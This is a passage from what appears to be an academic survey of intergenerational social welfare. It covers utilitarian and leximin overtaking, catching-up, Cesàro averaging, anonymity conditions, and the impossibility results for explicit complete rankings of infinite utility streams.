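Basu and Mitra characterized the ranking that these conditions generate without a continuity condition. It ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ if, up to some generation, the total for $x$ is at least as large as the total for $y$, and after that generation $x$ is never below $y$. This is the utilitarian counterpart of the leximin ranking of Bossert and colleagues, and it too does not resolve most conflicts among infinitely many generations. Basu and Mitra still found that it selects a unique best path in a certain class of economic models.

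### The overtaking theorem

Preference continuity extends the sum rule to such conflicts. Utilitarian overtaking ranks $x$ above $y$ if there is a date $N$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i > \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \quad \text{for every } n \geq N.$$

The streams tie if their running totals are equal at every cut-off from some date on, and are otherwise unranked. As Kamaga and Kojima state the theorem, a social welfare relation satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity, two-generation unit comparability and weak preference continuity if and only if utilitarian overtaking is a subrelation of it.

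The conditions lead to overtaking by the same argument as for leximin, except that the sum rule now compares each hybrid with $y$ and settles ties. In the other direction, strong Pareto, finite anonymity and weak preference continuity also follow much as before, but unit comparability may not. Utilitarian overtaking itself satisfies it, because adding the same amounts to both streams never changes the difference between their running totals. But a fuller ranking could keep all of overtaking's comparisons, add only that $(1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$ is better than $(0, 1, 0, 1, \ldots)$ and whatever transitivity then requires, and leave the two unranked once generation 1 gets an extra unit in both. The "if" part therefore holds only if we limit unit comparability to streams that agree after some date. This limit doesn't affect the derivation of overtaking, which uses the condition only for such streams.

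Basu and Mitra's version includes this limit. Their *partial unit comparability* applies to streams with a common tail, but it allows additions for any number of generations, even infinitely many. They combine it with *consistency*, their counterpart of preference continuity, which replaces the tails of both streams with zeros. Its weak version also covers ties, so two streams tie if their heads followed by zeros tie at every late cut-off.

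This leads to the same ranking because partial unit comparability lets us add the tail of $y$ to both streams without changing their ranking. Comparing $(x^{-n}, 0, 0, \ldots)$ with $(y^{-n}, 0, 0, \ldots)$ is therefore equivalent to comparing $(x^{-n}, y^{+n})$ with $y$, as Asheim and Tungodden do. Using zeros thus doesn't require assuming that well-being ends or that zero is a special level.

Replacing weak preference continuity with the strong version leads to *catching-up*, under which $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if its running total is at least as high at every late cut-off. Basu and Mitra obtain the same ranking from a strong version of consistency. Catching-up settles some pairs that overtaking leaves open because the running totals keep meeting. Kamaga and Kojima give an example:

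$$x = (1, 1, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac19, \tfrac19, \ldots), \qquad y = (1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac29, \tfrac29, \ldots).$$

The running totals are equal at odd dates, and $x$ is ahead at even dates. Catching-up therefore ranks $x$ higher, while overtaking does not rank the pair.

Both criteria depend on the order in which generations live. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) contrasts this with Ramsey's reason for being impartial. Suppose infinitely many generations get 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, and infinitely many others get 0 in $x$ and 1 in $y$. If the order has two of the first group for every one of the second, as in $x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, then $x$ overtakes $y$. If the same generations were reordered to have two of the second group for every one of the first, $y$ would overtake $x$. This reversal is hard to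 defend for someone who thinks dates of birth are morally irrelevant.

### When two streams have the same total

If two streams have finite totals and one total is larger, overtaking ranks that stream higher, since its running total must eventually move ahead and stay there. Equal totals don't guarantee a tie. Compare

$$x = (1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots) \quad \text{and} \quad y = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \ldots).$$

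The streams $x$ and $y$ both add up to 1. But the running total of $x$ is 1 at every date, while that of $y$ goes 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, never reaching 1. Overtaking therefore ranks $x$ above $y$.

Weak preference continuity makes this unavoidable. The hybrid that follows $x$ for $n$ generations and then $y$ has a total of 1 plus the sum of $y$'s remaining terms, which is always more than 1. By the sum rule, every hybrid is better than $y$, so $x$ must be better too. Kamaga and Kojima point out that a ranking that treated streams with equal finite totals as equally good would have to drop preference continuity.

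This counts against overtaking as an account of what utilitarians value, because $x$ and $y$ should tie if only total well-being matters. The problem also arises in futures where well-being doesn't die out. Adding 5 to every entry gives $(6, 5, 5, \ldots)$ and $(5, 5.5, 5.25, \ldots)$, which could describe two policies whose effects fade, and overtaking still favours the first. The problem is limited, though, because the ranking only breaks what would otherwise be a tie, and an arbitrarily small permanent increase in the total of $y$ would reverse it.

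### How much the choice of utility function decides

A more familiar complaint is that the sum rule makes (10, 0) as good as (5, 5). Utilitarians usually reply that the numbers measure well-being, not consumption. An extra unit of consumption does less for someone who already has plenty, so equal sharing often produces more total well-being. How much equality this supports depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls, which is determined by the curvature of the *utility function* that converts consumption into well-being.

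Asheim and Buchholz use this dependence to answer the objection that undiscounted utilitarianism requires too much sacrifice from the present generation. In a productive economy, saving turns a small loss now into a larger gain later. Rawls objected that utilitarianism could require poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for richer ones. In calculations by James Mirrlees and Chakravarty, the present generation would have to save around half of national output. Some economists have defended discounting as the remedy.

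Their example has two generations and a technology that turns each unit saved by the first into four for the second. Consumption $c_1$ and $c_2$ must satisfy $c_1 + c_2/4 \leq 2$. The second and third rows below are theirs, and the other two use the same constraint.

| Utility of consuming $c$ | Weight on generation 2 | Best feasible $(c_1, c_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{c}$ | 1 | (0.4, 6.4) |
| $\sqrt{c}$ | 1/2 | (1, 4) |
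| $\ln c$ | 1 | (1, 4) |
| $c$ up to 1.6, then flat | 1 | (1.6, 1.6) |

Halving the weight on generation 2 raises generation 1's consumption from 0.4 to 1. A more curved utility function has the same effect and treats the generations equally. A function with a sharp enough bend leads to complete equality.

Asheim and Buchholz prove that this holds for infinitely many generations in three standard kinds of economy: one with fixed returns to capital in each period, one with diminishing returns, and one that depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil. Any efficient path along which consumption never falls can be the unique undiscounted optimum for some utility function. Along such a path, later consumption has a lower price in terms of consumption today. They build a utility function with a straight segment between each consumption level on the path and the next, and choose the slopes so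 that at each date the path's own level maximizes utility minus consumption times its price. Where this makes the function flat at high levels, a second utility function breaks the ties, so strong Pareto still holds.

The result undermines the argument for discounting, particularly in the resource economy, where any constant positive discount rate drives consumption towards zero in the long run even if a steady positive level is feasible. But the result also suggests that utilitarianism offers little guidance, because utilitarian rankings as a class exclude only the paths that strong Pareto and finite anonymity already exclude, which are those that are inefficient or decline.

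A utilitarian can answer that nobody has to apply the whole class. Once we fix the utility function, the ranking of paths is as definite as the criterion allows. If well-being is a fact about people's lives, we cannot choose the function to get the path we want. Asheim and Buchholz instead interpret the function's curvature as society's aversion to inequality between generations, and doubt that ethical axioms alone can determine it. On that view, the charge of emptiness is stronger.

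Even then, the same function has to work for other decisions. The one in their proof bends at exactly the consumption levels that occur on the path it is meant to support, and would be hard to defend for an economy with a different path. The result shows that utilitarianism need not require extreme saving, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that a utilitarian could justify any non-declining path in good faith. The 2004 theorem can't settle that question, because it takes the well-being numbers as given.

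### Averaging over the long run

Kensei Nakamura, an economist at Hitotsubashi University, starts from a similar sum rule but reaches a different criterion. The *Cesàro average* of a stream is the limit of the average well-being of the first $T$ generations as $T$ grows:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t.$$

Nakamura first considers bounded streams for which this limit exists. Ranking them by the limit gives a complete, explicit ranking, and small changes in everybody's well-being cause only small changes in a stream's value. The ranking also agrees with the limit of discounted utilitarianism, suitably scaled, as the discount rate goes to zero.

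In one characterization, Nakamura combines finite anonymity, ordinary continuity and a one-generation version of unit comparability with two further conditions. *Uniform Pareto* requires a strict preference only if every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount. *Mean consistency* compares two streams after replacing the tail of each, beyond some cut-off, with the average of its own head. If the first altered stream is at least as good as the second at every late cut-off, then the first original stream must be at least as good as the second. The only complete ranking of these streams that satisfies all five conditions is the ranking by Cesàro average.

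The sum rule, uniform Pareto and continuity together conflict with strong Pareto. If generation 1 gains 1 unit and nobody else is affected, the sum rule makes this as good as giving $1/m$ to each of the first $m$ generations. For large enough $m$, $1/m$ is less than 0.01, so by uniform Pareto the gain to generation 1 is worse than giving every generation 0.01. The same holds for any other fixed positive amount, however small. By continuity, the gain can't be better than giving nobody anything. The same reasoning applies to a gain of a million units, and to gains for any finite number of generations.

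Under the Cesàro criterion, $(5, 5, 5, \ldots)$ is no better than a future in which the first million generations have 0 and everyone after them has 5. Even infinitely many losses may not matter if they are rare enough, for example if only generations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have 0. Overtaking can also require a large sacrifice from the present for a small permanent gain, but only if later generations' gains add up to at least the loss. The Cesàro criterion permits the sacrifice even if nobody benefits. That seems a worse defect than incompleteness to anyone who began with the idea that each generation's gains count.

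Completeness also becomes harder to obtain once we admit all bounded streams. For example, one such stream has one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit. Nakamura proves that the same conditions then allow many complete rankings, all of which rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ whenever catching-up does, though they may rank the two equally where catching-up ranks $x$ strictly higher. Some of these rankings assign the doubling stream a value of 1/3 and others 2/3, so the conditions don't determine whether it is better than a constant stream of 1/2.

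## Where the two rankings disagree, and what neither can settle

Leximin overtaking and utilitarian overtaking disagree about streams as simple as

$$(0, 2, 2, 2, \ldots) \quad \text{and} \quad (1, 1, 1, 1, \ldots).$$

The running totals of $(0, 2, 2, \ldots)$ and $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ are both 2 after two generations. After three, the first stream leads by 4 to 3, and its lead grows by 1 with each further generation, so utilitarian overtaking ranks it higher. Leximin overtaking ranks $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ higher, because the lowest entry in each of its heads is 1, compared with 0 for $(0, 2, 2, \ldots)$.

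### Levels or gains

The utilitarian needs fewer assumptions than the egalitarian to rank $(0, 2, 2, 2, \ldots)$ against $(1, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$, because only the egalitarian needs preference continuity. By the sum rule, $(0, 2, 2, 2, \ldots)$ is as good as $(1, 1, 2, 2, \ldots)$, which is better than $(1, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ by strong Pareto. Without continuity, the egalitarian's other conditions favor generation 1 only when finitely many other generations lose, as in the saving example. Someone who accepts Hammond equity but rejects continuity could therefore side with the utilitarian about this pair.

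In other cases the utilitarian needs continuity too. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare

$$u = (1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \ldots) \quad \text{and} \quad v = (0, \tfrac34, \tfrac58, \tfrac{9}{16}, \ldots).$$

Generation 1 is a full unit worse off in $v$ than in $u$, while the later generations gain 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. Egalitarians and utilitarians should both favour $u$, and both overtaking rankings do. But every generation after the first is better off in $v$, so neither group can derive the preference for $u$ without some form of continuity.

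The two rankings disagree about $(0, 2, 2, \ldots)$ and $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ because leximin overtaking satisfies Hammond equity, which depends on levels of well-being, while utilitarian overtaking satisfies unit comparability, which depends only on gains and losses. Adding 5 to generation 1 in both streams gives $(5, 2, 2, \ldots)$ and $(6, 1, 1, \ldots)$. The gains and losses between the streams stay the same, so the utilitarian ranking does too. Leximin overtaking now ranks $(5, 2, 2, \ldots)$ higher, since generation 1 is no longer the worst off.

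In this example, the utilitarian ranking doesn't depend on how we measure gains, though with finitely many generations it often does. Suppose we rescale well-being so that 0 and 1 stay where they are and 2 becomes 1.01. Each later generation now gains only 0.01, but $(0, 1.01, 1.01, \ldots)$ still moves ahead for good at generation 102. Any rescaling that keeps 2 above 1 and gives 0 a finite value changes only when this happens. Adding up well-being with extra but limited weight for the worse off therefore gives the same ranking as utilitarianism here. Anyone who rejects that ranking has to hold that the worst-off generation's claim is absolute.

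Facts about well-being could settle part of this dispute. If we cannot tell whether generation 1 is worse off than the others, the case for $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ fails. If we can compare both levels and gains, further measurement will not help, and we still face the moral question of whether enough gains to better-off generations can ever outweigh a loss to the worst-off one.

### Whether the order of generations may matter

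A different dispute cuts across the egalitarian and utilitarian camps. It concerns the alternating streams

$$x = (1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots) \quad \text{and} \quad y = (0, 1, 0, 1, \ldots).$$

Both versions of catching-up rank $x$ higher, and both versions of overtaking leave the pair unranked. Many people would consider $x$ and $y$ equally good, since swapping each odd generation with the next one turns $x$ into $y$.

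*Fixed-step anonymity*, which Luc Lauwers introduced in 1997, requires indifference to any rearrangement that moves entries only within consecutive blocks of some fixed length. The two streams here differ by such a rearrangement, with blocks of length 2, so the condition ranks them as equally good. It also covers every finite rearrangement, because we can choose blocks long enough for the first to contain all the moves. Fixed-step anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto, but Kamaga and Kojima prove that no ranking can satisfy these two conditions together with strong preference continuity.

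Their proof uses the alternating streams. As we saw, strong preference continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity together imply that $x$ is better than $y$, because the hybrid that follows $x$ up to a cut-off and $y$ afterwards is as good as $y$ at even cut-offs and better than $y$ at odd ones. This contradicts fixed-step anonymity, which makes $x$ and $y$ equally good.

Weak preference continuity has no such consequence, because it applies only if the hybrid is better at *every* late cut-off. Kamaga and Kojima show that no other pair is incompatible by constructing two rankings, one egalitarian and one utilitarian, that satisfy all the conditions. Each places one stream above another if some fixed-step rearrangement of the first overtakes some fixed-step rearrangement of the second.

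Two such rankings of the same pair cannot conflict. Suppose a rearrangement of $a$ overtakes one of $b$, while another rearrangement of $b$ overtakes another of $a$. Up to any date that is a multiple of all four block lengths, each rearranged stream contains the same numbers as the original. If that date is late enough, the head of $a$ would therefore have to be both better and worse than the head of $b$. This argument does not work for catching-up, because a catching-up preference can depend entirely on dates between the multiples, like the odd dates above.

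Fixed-step anonymity adds strict preferences as well as ties. Overtaking alone cannot rank $(1, 1, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \ldots)$ against $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac29, \tfrac29, \ldots)$, because their running totals are equal infinitely often. Swapping neighbours in the second stream gives $(\tfrac23, 1, \tfrac29, \tfrac23, \ldots)$, whose running total is lower than the first stream's at every date.

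Asheim and colleagues object that fixed-step anonymity conflicts with Koopmans's *stationarity*, under which a first generation that fares equally well in both streams makes no difference to how they compare. Adding a generation with 0 to the front of both alternating streams turns $x$ into $(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$, which is $y$ and therefore as good as $x$. It turns $y$ into $(0, 0, 1, 0, 1, \ldots)$, which is worse than $x$ by strong Pareto, since it differs from $x$ only in giving generation 1 less. The added generation fares equally well in both streams, yet adding it turns the tie into a strict preference.

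Catching-up satisfies stationarity, but its preference for $x$ reverses if we swap odd and even dates in both streams. Asheim and colleagues therefore propose *time-invariant overtaking*, which compares finite groups of generations instead of heads. It ranks one stream above another if the finite rule (leximin or the sum of well-being) does so for some finite group and for every larger finite group that contains it. Relabelling the dates in both streams doesn't change the ranking, since the definition doesn't depend on their order.

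| Ranking, in leximin or utilitarian form | $(1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ and $(0,1,0,1,\ldots)$ | Can a shared first generation change the ranking? | Can relabelling dates in both streams change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | unranked | no | yes |
| Catching-up | $(1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ better | no | yes |
| Kamaga and Kojima's fixed-step version | tied | yes | yes |
| Time-invariant overtaking | unranked | no | no |

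Time-invariant overtaking still ranks $u$ above $v$. Its utilitarian form ranks one stream above another if some finite group gains more in total from the first stream than any finite group loses. Generation 1 gains 1 from $u$, and the generations that do worse lose at most 1/2 in total.

The two rankings also still disagree about $(0, 2, 2, \ldots)$ and $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$, so their disagreement doesn't result from reading streams from the front. The utilitarian ranking favours $(0, 2, 2, \ldots)$ because generations 2 and 3 together gain 2 from it, while only generation 1 loses, and it loses 1. Leximin favours $(1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ for every finite group that includes generation 1.

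Time-invariant overtaking ranks fewer pairs of streams than overtaking does. Overtaking ranks $(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$ above $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, \ldots)$, because two generations out of every three do better. Time-invariant overtaking doesn't rank them, because we can add enough of the generations that do worse to any finite group to reverse the comparison. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the proportion "two out of every three" matters morally when both groups are infinite.

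### Positions and people

All these rankings satisfy strong Pareto, which compares streams position by position. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, argue that this makes little sense if the entries stand for individual people. A climate policy affects who has children and when, and so who will exist and how many people there will be. If we list people in order of birth, the millionth person under one policy is not the millionth under another, so a higher number at that position doesn't mean that anybody has gained. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, likewise finds that common notions of efficiency break down when populations differ in identity or size.

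Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber turn this into an argument for strong anonymity, which covers every rearrangement. They start with complete descriptions of possible futures, including who lives in them, and make two assumptions:

- If two futures contain the same people with the same well-being, they are equally good, however we list those people. This is *Pareto indifference*.
- We cannot observe who future people will be, so we have only the list of well-being levels to go by. For each list to be as good as itself, all futures with that list must be equally good, whoever lives in them.

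For any list and any rearrangement of it, some future with the original list contains the same people, at the same levels, as some future with the rearranged list. Pareto indifference implies that these futures are equally good, so by the second assumption the lists are equally good too.

The cost to Pareto goes beyond losing the strong version. *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* adapts an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which everybody's position improves and strong anonymity still requires a tie. Picture a ladder of well-being levels with no top or bottom rung:

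$$\ldots, \tfrac15, \tfrac14, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac34, \tfrac45, \ldots$$

Suppose there are endless levels of wellbeing, with no highest or lowest, and one person at each. If everyone moves up one level, everyone is better off, but each level still has exactly one person, so the new stream is a rearrangement of the old one.

In 2020, Asheim and colleagues asked how much sensitivity to individual gains can remain. They assume strong anonymity and ordinary continuity. They also assume that raising someone's well-being never makes a stream worse, and that a gain to a worse-off person outweighs a sufficiently small loss to a better-off one. Under these assumptions, one person's gain can make a stream better only if all but finitely many others are better off than that person by at least some fixed margin.

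They also assume that if adding one person at some level is acceptable, adding infinitely many at that level is too. It follows that $(1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots)$ is no better than $(0, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and that adding people to an infinite population never improves it, however well off the added people are.

Lauwers doubts that strong anonymity suits generations that follow one another in time. In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams* (2011), he compares two streams made up of the same numbers. In the first, every generation has a well-being of 1,000,000 except those at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which have levels below 1. In the second, only the generations at those positions have 1,000,000, and all the others are below 1. Under strong anonymity, the two streams are equally good. He argues that for an ordered sequence we should consider how often each level occurs, just as a weekly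 event differs from a yearly one even if both happen infinitely often.

Lauwers grants that such frequencies are irrelevant for an unordered set of individuals, while Asheim and colleagues grant that strong anonymity is hard to defend if every generation has the same fixed size. They discuss an example by Van Liedekerke and Lauwers in which each generation has 100 people, and either 99 of them have 1 and one has 0, or 99 have 0 and one has 1.

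The argument from unknown identities doesn't fully answer this example, because we can observe that 99 people in 100 do well under one policy without knowing who any of them are. A full answer also needs Pareto indifference. Suppose the same people could live equally good lives under either arrangement and only their dates of birth differed, so that the fortunate made up 99 percent of each generation in one case and 1 percent in the other. Anyone who thinks these futures are equally good has a strong reason to accept strong anonymity. Preferring the first means letting dates of birth matter, even though they make no one's life better or worse.

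### A complete leximin ranking

Strong anonymity does allow a complete ranking that we can write down. Asheim and Zuber obtain one by ignoring every generation that has infinitely many others below it. They use the stream's *limit inferior*, the lowest level around which infinitely many entries cluster. If only finitely many entries are below this level, they lower every entry above it to that level. If infinitely many are below, they keep only those. They then sort the resulting entries from lowest to highest and apply leximin.

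An egalitarian has a reason to ignore a generation when infinitely many others are worse off, because Hammond equity gives each of them priority over it. But the ranking treats $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$ as no better than $(0, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$, even though one generation gains and no one loses.

The complete ranking can also contradict leximin overtaking. Asheim and Zuber compare $(0, 1, 1, 1, \ldots)$ with $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \ldots)$. Leximin overtaking ranks the declining stream higher because all its entries are above 0, while the other stream contains a 0. The complete ranking treats the declining stream as $(0, 0, 0, \ldots)$, since its entries cluster around 0, and so ranks $(0, 1, 1, \ldots)$ higher. Two extensions of the same finite rule therefore give opposite answers, and here the complete one agrees with utilitarian overtaking. Its answer also seems more plausible,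 since well-being in the declining stream eventually falls below any positive level and stays there.

### Why no explicit ranking fills all the gaps

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, continuous ranking of streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In 2003, Basu and Mitra proved that even without continuity, no function can assign each stream a number so that better streams get higher numbers, if the ranking satisfies both conditions.

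Streams of 0s and 1s are enough to show this. Suppose there were such a function. Let $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$ be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x(r)$ be the stream that gives generation $n$ a 1 if $q_n < r$, and a 0 otherwise. Let $x^+(r)$ be the same stream with one 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, the function gives $x^+(r)$ a higher value than $x(r)$, so there is a gap between the two values.

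Now take a larger number $s$. Everyone who has 1 in $x(r)$ also has 1 in $x(s)$, and so do infinitely many others. Finite anonymity lets us move the extra 1 in $x^+(r)$ to one of those others, if necessary, without changing how the stream ranks. Strong Pareto then ranks $x(s)$ above $x^+(r)$, so the gap for $s$ lies above the gap for $r$. The gaps for different real numbers therefore don't overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the function cannot exist.

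Complete rankings without a numerical scale exist, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. Zame and Lauwers showed that this reliance is unavoidable. In a 2010 paper, Lauwers derived a *non-Ramsey set* from any such ranking. A non-Ramsey set sorts the infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both, and nobody can construct one explicitly. The problem remains if a strict preference is required only when every generation gains. Asheim and Zuber cite a theorem of Zame's that no explicitly described complete ranking can be proved to satisfy this weaker requirement together with finite anonymity.

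In *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Lauwers (2014) would rather give up completeness than rely on non-constructive mathematics to answer a moral question, and sees the resulting gaps in the ranking as a consequence of taking an unbiased position. This view fits time-invariant overtaking better than ordinary overtaking, which leaves gaps but still favours some generations because of the order in which they live.

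Recent work weakens Pareto instead. Nakamura's Cesàro ranking does this for streams whose long-run average exists. In *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity* (2025), Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber combine strong anonymity with conditions on continuity, equity and population size to obtain a criterion they call Strongly Anonymous Utilitarianism. This criterion cannot satisfy strong Pareto in general, but in Ramsey's model of saving it still selects a stream that is both efficient and sustainable.

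Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber are still working on what efficiency can mean when we don't know who will exist. In *Evaluating Climate Policies by the Pareto Principle* (2022), they specify conditions under which people's positions in space and time don't matter. Asheim lists a March 2026 paper with the same co-authors and subtitle, "Efficiency when future identities are unobservable".

No theorem of this kind can supply the explicit ranking that Zame and Lauwers ruled out. But leaving some futures unranked may not matter for a particular decision. A planner needs only to find a feasible future that no other feasible future beats, so it makes no difference whether two futures are tied or unranked. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee point out that only additional strict preferences narrow the choice. Whether incompleteness is a practical problem therefore depends on how many unbeaten futures there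 are in the economy in question.
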